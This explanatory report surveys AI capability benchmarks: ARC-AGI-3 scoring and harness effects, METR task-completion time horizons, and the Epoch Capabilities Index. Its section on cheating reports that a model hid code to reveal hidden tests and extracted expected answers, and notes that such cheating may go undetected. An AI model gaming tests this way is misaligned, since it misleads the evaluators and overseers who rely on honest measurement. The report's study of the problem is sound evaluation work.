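Evaluators would test the AI on many private tasks for each faculty, and an independent group would check the tasks and results. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would calculate the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms, and they would publish the ten results as a profile.

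Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real-world settings. This is a demanding standard, because few people are above the median at everything. A stronger system would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

This design fixes two weaknesses of the Hendrycks score, since it has a real human baseline and no total score that could hide a zero in one ability. But it has not yet produced results. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and invited researchers to help build the missing tests in a hackathon.

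Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing whole AI products, which combine a model with instructions, tools and other software, because that is what people use. They acknowledge that the same model can then seem more intelligent when it has better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator. This problem was central to the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 later in 2026.

### Three generations of ARC-AGI

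*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) sums up the principle behind the ARC-AGI tests as "easy for humans, hard for AI." The tasks use only basic knowledge that almost everyone has, such as that objects persist and can collide. They avoid language and specialist facts, so a system can't succeed simply by having read more than people.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three versions of the test. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per task. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten rules. The best score in the 2024 competition was 53.5%. At the end of that period, OpenAI's o1 and o3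 models, which reason at length before answering, made a breakthrough on the test.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks need several steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes each. The designers tested the tasks on more than 400 people with no training. The winning team in the 2025 competition, which limited entrants' computing power, scored 24%. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85%.

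By then the designers suspected that both tests had lost some of their value. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, so very little in the real test is new to it. When the designers checked Google's Gemini 3, it used ARC's own numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although they had not mentioned ARC or the numbering. They concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data during training.

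ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, so they have to explore, work out how the game works and what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 110 are private. The private games are harder and deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes practising on the public set less useful.

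### How ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency

Ten members of the public tried each game in person, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. OpenAI has an interest in making the human standard look lower, but it based the estimate on the official records of play.

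The score depends on how many actions a player takes. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it, so people who gave up don't affect it. An AI's score for the level is the baseline divided by its own number of actions, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25% of the credit.

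Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that completes all five levels but takes twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. The designers chose this rule to penalise systems that try things at random until something works.

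The score counts only actions in the game, so an AI can do any amount of internal calculation between moves without losing credit. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to people. ARC Prize paid its testers for each session, plus $5 for every game they completed, which gave them a reason to finish quickly but not to save moves.

### One model, two scores

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In September ARC Prize published scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same day.

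The same model was run in a different harness, the software that shows the model each new screen, carries out its chosen action and determines how much of its earlier work it can still see. The official harness, which OpenAI had complained about in July, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest parts. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn.

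OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both arrangements on its semi-private set, the 55 private games it uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls them the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and the Provider Adapter harness, which adds retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize also varied how much private reasoning the model did before each move.

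| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. The adapter raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 45 at high effort. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no extra reasoning beat Astra at maximum effort without the adapter by 34 points. The 99.9% run, which used the adapter, also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run without it.

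Under the Standard harness, Astra surprisingly did better with no private reasoning than with low reasoning effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, this is further evidence that Astra's main difficulty under this harness was retaining its earlier conclusions.

The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models from different companies because ARC Prize gives them all the same minimal setup. Compared with the earlier results of 0.5% and 7.8%, it shows very rapid progress under similar conditions. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this setup, deciding for itself what to write down.

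The 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do as people would use it. It also seems the fairer comparison with human players, who remember why they made their last move. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This supports the claim that Astra learns unfamiliar games of this kind in as few moves as people do. However, if the 99.9% run covered each of the 55 games once, it cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

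News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits its own launch coverage did so without mentioning the harness. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings is not a good comparison either, because it comes from the easier public games.

OpenAI's adapter settings are general features of its products and contain no strategies for ARC games. The test's designers had good reason to worry about adapters that coach a model. In their early trials, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another game. Outsiders can't examine Astra's training data, however, so they can't rule out that it practised on similar games.

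ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now identifies which harness produced each result. Any law or company policy that uses such a test would also need to specify the harness. If a rule had required extra safety checks for models scoring at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have reached that threshold with one harness and scored well below it with the other.

### What a saturated ARC test leaves open

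Machines have made large gains on all three ARC tests, and scores on the third rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within about six months. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the tests do not measure distance from AGI, since machines keep beating them and AGI has not clearly arrived.

ARC Prize replies that it said from the start that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. It aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so it expects to build a new test each time AI catches up with the old one. Its president, Greg Kamradt, calls Astra's result a "meaningful step change" on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page. But ARC-AGI-3's games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most real-world problems. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

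This is a good answer to anyone who treats 99.9% as proof of AGI. It also fits the history of the series, because ARC-AGI-1 did detect the arrival of models that reason before answering. It is less convincing as a defence of using the score to measure how far AI is from AGI. The designers choose tasks that current systems fail, so every new test starts near zero however capable those systems are in other ways. The scoring rule also hides partial progress. ARC Prize stops an AI that takes five times the baseline number of actions on a level, and one that finishes just before that point earns only 4%. A score of 0.5% in March was therefore little help in predicting what would happen by September.

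ARC Prize was also surprised to find that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games. Scores on a test like this can stay low for a long time and then rise very quickly, so they are more useful for confirming a new ability than for predicting one.

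Astra's result would add little to the ten-ability score. Hendrycks and colleagues count the kind of abstract reasoning that ARC tests as part of on-the-spot reasoning. Even if Astra's performance earned full marks for induction and adaptation, that would add only three points to GPT-5's total of 57. Long-term memory storage is worth ten points, but a game that most people finish in a few minutes cannot test it.

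## METR's time horizon: how long a task AI can complete

Most paid work takes people much longer than an ARC game. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

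METR chose task length as its measure because AI agents often have the skills for each step of a task but fail to string the steps together. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

### From task times to a horizon

METR publishes its method and results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page usually called its tracker. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score.

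METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who checked the task for errors.

Next, METR runs the model six times on each task, with limits on time and on how much text the model can produce. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and correct the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

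Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0% and 100%, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H / t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the logarithm is zero, so the probability of success is 50%.

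Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. Each halving of the task multiplies the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Raising the odds from 1 to 1 (50% success) to 4 to 1 (80% success) takes ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.31 halvings. The 80% horizon is therefore 240 / 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
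|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

On the same curve, the 99% horizon is only about 72 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is for people. They are often misread as the time an AI can work unsupervised, including in Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking*. Agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed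 results on the rest.

### The readings so far

METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The new set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14.

METR also replaced the software it uses to run the tests. This had a modest effect, unlike the change of harness on ARC-AGI-3. METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software. The horizons for o3 were 116 and 119 minutes, and those for the other two models also changed very little.

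On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following quirks in the data too closely. The correction lowered the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. In the table below, the figures up to GPT-5 come from METR's January results, and the later ones come from the corrected data that Metavert retrieved on 6 October 2026.

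| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min (32–106) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min (74–201) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min (117–480) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
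| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |

The choice of success rate can change which model looks better. Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini has the longer 80% horizon. Opus's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, but it is less reliable on short ones. The 80% figure is more useful for deciding how much work to give an agent without checking every result.

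Progress can also look different at the two rates. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only 6%. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, took this as a sign that noise had inflated the 50% figure. Mythos Preview then more than doubled the previous best 80% horizon, which makes the apparent stall at 80% look temporary. METR considers the long-run trends at the two rates very similar.

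As of 6 October, the tracker's last logged update was on 8 May, when METR added Mythos Preview. METR had not yet added Claude Opus 5.5, although it had published an evaluation of the model on 22 September. On 20 November it released a new version of the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

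### How fast is the horizon growing?

METR and others give several doubling times, and small differences between them compound quickly. The last column below shows what a 12-hour horizon would grow to after one year at each doubling time.

| Doubling time | What it describes | Growth in one year | From 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025, January fit | 3.6 times | 44 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023, January fit | 6.9 times | 83 hours |
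| 129 days | Since 2023, corrected fit | 7.1 times | 85 hours |
| About 120 days | The rounded "every four months" | 8.2 times | 99 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024, January fit | 17 times | 206 hours |

The horizon would reach a little over one 40-hour working week at the slowest rate and about five at the fastest. The corrected doubling time of 129 days has a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, so the data since 2023 are consistent with the horizon growing by a factor of 5 to 11 a year.

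The doubling times in the table differ mostly because their trends start on different dates. Growth was faster after 2023 than before, so a trend that starts later has a shorter doubling time. This looks like the shrinking doubling time that a singularity would require.

But part of the speed-up depends on which tasks METR used. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 days with the new ones. The new tasks lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

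The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

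This matters for the 89-day figure because the best models crossed most of the easy stretch in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks. The easy stretch may explain some of the apparent acceleration, but it can't explain all of it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes on the January figures, entirely above the easy stretch. It doubled about every 113 days, which is slower than every 89 days but much faster than every 196.

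METR describes the trend as exponential. Its 2025 paper found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the kind of curve that reaches infinity by a fixed date. However, that comparison included only models released up to March 2025, so it left out most of the recent rapid growth.

A faster rate may not last, either. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which developers train models by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but once it uses a large share, they can expand it only as fast as they add computing power overall. The post therefore predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Even then, the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 would have left models with horizons about ten times longer than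 the old trend implied.

### Too few long tasks

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could tell that the model's horizon was at least several hours but could not set a useful upper limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

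Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the suite "nearly saturated," and in May METR added a warning to the tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimate for Mythos Preview, 17.4 hours, is past that limit, and METR reported it as "at least 16 hours." The UK's AI Security Institute has a similar problem with its cyber tests and can only get a horizon by limiting how much text models can produce.

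METR has few long tasks, and even fewer human timings for them. In January it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the other 26. If those estimates are systematically too high, the strongest models' horizons will be too. The confidence intervals don't cover this error, because METR calculates them by resampling the tasks and the AI's runs while keeping the human times fixed. Paying several experts to spend days on each task would help, but it would be slow and expensive.

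In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes the human data more broadly, arguing that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. He also estimates that almost two-thirds of the tasks METR originally took from HCAST, one of its task collections, carry some risk of contamination, meaning models may have seen the answers or related material in training. For about a third, he says, the solutions are in the training data. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace most office workers.

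These are good reasons to doubt the exact number of hours, but they affect the trend less. If METR's contractors were consistently 50% slower than typical experts, every horizon would be 50% too long and the doubling time would stay the same. Contamination could distort the trend only if newer models had memorised more of the answers than older ones, which is possible but hard for outsiders to check.

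### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it could not make a robust estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

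| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants the work done, since a model that steals the answer hasn't done it. But the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Excluding the cheating runs avoids that problem but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting cheating as success mixes the ability to do the task with the ability to cheat. The answer to whether GPT-5.6 Sol could do a 40-hour task half the time therefore depends on which rule is used.

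METR did not endorse any of the three figures. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and it did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. OpenAI had supplied some of those scores and had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result of that review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

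GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case of a wider problem with cheating. According to Metavert, METR's May 2026 risk report found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. METR uses AI systems, keyword searches and human reviewers to detect cheating. If models get better at hiding it, some of the rise in measured time horizons could come from undetected cheating.

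### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

A model can also pass every test honestly and still produce work that isn't good enough to use. METR studied this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source software and automatic tests check their fixes. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions by recent agents.

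SWE-bench Verified is not part of the time-horizon suite, so this result doesn't translate directly into a shorter horizon. But if maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, the model in the earlier example would produce acceptable work on only 25% of four-hour tasks, and it would not reach 50% on tasks of any length.

METR concludes only that people who take benchmark scores at face value may overestimate how useful agents are without human feedback or further effort to improve their output. A junior programmer's first attempt often needs changes too, so some of the rejected solutions may have needed only another round of work. METR has found elsewhere that AI performs substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole than when the work is scored automatically.

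In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large and growing. He relies mainly on companies' internal data, such as the figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which show that OpenAI's agents succeeded 46% of the time in October on research tasks of two to four hours. He accepts that METR understands the problem, and METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most valuable work.

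### Adding money to the comparison

A time horizon doesn't include the cost of running the AI. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that current models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of the cost of human labour, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. The estimate uses the average cost of a successful run. If failed runs cost the same and half of all runs fail, each success costs about 6% of the cost of human labour, excluding the cost of checking the work.

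*Metrics of Agent Ability*, a note published in July 2026 (METR, 2026), sets out alternatives to the usual time horizon. It describes people and AI agents each by a curve that relates spending to results. The usual time horizon takes one point on the human curve, such as the result a person achieved in eight hours, and records only whether the AI matched it. A "continuous" horizon uses the AI's full score and estimates how much a person would have to spend to equal it. This uses more of the data, but METR would have to measure human performance at many levels of spending.

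An agent might make a program 15% faster for $200 but get no further with more money. A person might need $1,500 to achieve the same 15% but then keep improving the program. The agent is the better choice for budgets below $1,500, and the person is better above that. METR calls this threshold the expenditure horizon. It suits tasks where agents make quick early gains and people catch up later, which METR thinks is true of most tasks today.

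METR first applied the expenditure horizon to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the early results underwhelming but says newer models could change that. The speedrun bears more directly on self-acceleration than most of the 228 tasks, because making training faster is part of AI research.

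The expenditure horizon is undefined if the AI beats people at every level of spending, because the two curves never cross. METR notes that many comparisons with people stop being useful at that point. One that remains useful is the relative cost of reaching a fixed result. In the example, a person costs 7.5 times as much as the agent for a 15% improvement.

### What the horizon reveals about human equivalence

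The time horizon is good evidence about one kind of human equivalence. It shows roughly how long a well-defined software task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task would take a skilled person who is new to the project. By this measure, the best models went from tasks of a few minutes in 2023 to tasks of more than a working day in 2026. Even the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is well above the upper end for GPT-4, about 7 minutes.

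METR compares AI with a newcomer because its tasks require no knowledge of a particular workplace. An employee who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a day of an experienced professional's work.

The horizon also doesn't show whether AI is as reliable as people. METR calculates the length of a task only from people's successful attempts, so the result leaves out their failures. A model with an eight-hour horizon would match experts' success rate on eight-hour tasks if half of the experts also failed, but it would be far behind if nearly all of them succeeded. To find out, METR would have to compare success rates as well as times.

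A single time horizon cannot represent all intellectual work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR examined nine benchmarks in areas including mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Horizons in most areas grew at rates similar to the seven-month doubling METR originally found, but their lengths differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

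Even within computing, the length of task AI can complete depends on the type of work. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original source code. Agents could already complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks, far beyond the 16-hour limit of the main suite. An agent rebuilding an existing program has a definite target, which makes it easier to find and fix mistakes.

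The November tests included work without such a target. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, told MIT Technology Review that the results did not surprise him. Reinforcement learning has improved models' coding and mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Models could therefore reach month-long horizons on programming tasks while people still have to choose which research is worth doing.

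## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale from many benchmarks

METR had to add longer tasks as models became too capable for its old ones, and most benchmark makers face the same problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A newer, harder test can't replace a saturated one, because the models of 2020 would have scored near zero on it. To follow progress for longer, researchers have to combine many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) converts results from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model.

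### How the index joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical method. They assume that each AI model has one level of capability and each benchmark has one level of difficulty, and that the gap between the two largely determines the score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallow slope, because scores on it rise gradually as models improve. METR fits the same kind of S-curve, using task length in place of difficulty.

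Nobody can observe *C* or *D* directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. This was enough because a model with scores on two benchmarks links them, and the links form a chain from the oldest benchmarks to the newest. They left out any model with fewer than four results.

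Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the rankings, paid for the paper, and some of its staff helped write it. Epoch AI describes the index itself as an independent product and publishes the code.

### A worked example

Suppose three models take an old benchmark and two of them also take a new one. To keep the arithmetic simple, both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the old one has a difficulty of 0.

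| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 0 | 130 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 | 140 |
| C | 98% | 73% | 4 | 150 |

Model A scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 0. B scores 88% on the same benchmark, which corresponds to a capability of 2. B scores only 27% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above B's capability, at 3. C scores 73% on the new benchmark, so its capability is one unit above that difficulty, at 4. A was never tested on the new benchmark, but B's scores on both benchmarks put A and C on the same scale.

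C has nearly saturated the old benchmark, with a score of 98%. Estimated from that benchmark alone, its capability would be 3.5 if it had scored 97% and 4.6 if it had scored 99%. An error of one percentage point on the new benchmark would move the estimate by only about 0.05. Hard benchmarks therefore largely determine how the best models rank.

The last column multiplies each capability by five and adds 130. Epoch similarly sets its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It could have chosen 0 and 100 instead, which would have made every annual gain five times as large without changing what any model can do. A rate of 14 points a year therefore means little except in comparison with another rate on the same scale.

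Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons.

A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicts. Several Claude models do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models do better. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

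### The record since GPT-4

The frontier on any date is the highest score that any model has reached by then. These selected record-holders come from an Epoch AI analysis that uses data from 1 September 2026, except the last, which comes from Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
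| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
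| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* says it matched Anthropic's Fable on the index but gives no figure.

The frontier rises in steps, so a short-term rate depends heavily on when someone calculates it. No model in Epoch's data beat Claude Fable 5 between June and the end of August. By 31 August the frontier had risen by 12.5 points since GPT-5, or a little under 12 points a year. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the same calculation gave nearly 16 points a year.

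### When did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests for a change in the frontier's rate of improvement, using the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates for the change, fitting two straight lines that met at each date. The errors were smallest for 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

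Two lines will always fit at least as closely as one, so Epoch compared them using two standard criteria that penalise extra complexity. Two lines scored better on both. When Epoch repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, two lines scored better about 90% of the time on one criterion and 80% on the stricter one. The date and size of the speed-up are much less certain, with 90% intervals of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size.

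Ho and colleagues also found a 1.95-fold speed-up in April 2024, but they used much of the same data. When Epoch ran its test on METR's time horizons, it found a smaller speed-up of 40% in October 2024.

OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after Epoch's best estimate for the date of the change. This counts against the common view that reasoning models such as o1 caused the change. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, makes the same objection and adds that several models without such reasoning are on the faster trend.

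The method may explain part of the mismatch. Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so if progress jumped in September 2024, the steeper line had to start earlier to reach the higher level in time. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The reasoning line was already almost five points above the other that month, and it then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the other line.

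However, that rate of 6 points a year averages a slow period and a fast one. Among models without reasoning, the record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4's release, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. Reasoning models can't explain that change, because these figures exclude them. GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it appeared, so some of the apparent speed-up in spring 2024 may just be other models overtaking it.

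Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible curves for AI progress, including a hyperbola to represent a singularity. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, predicted best on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

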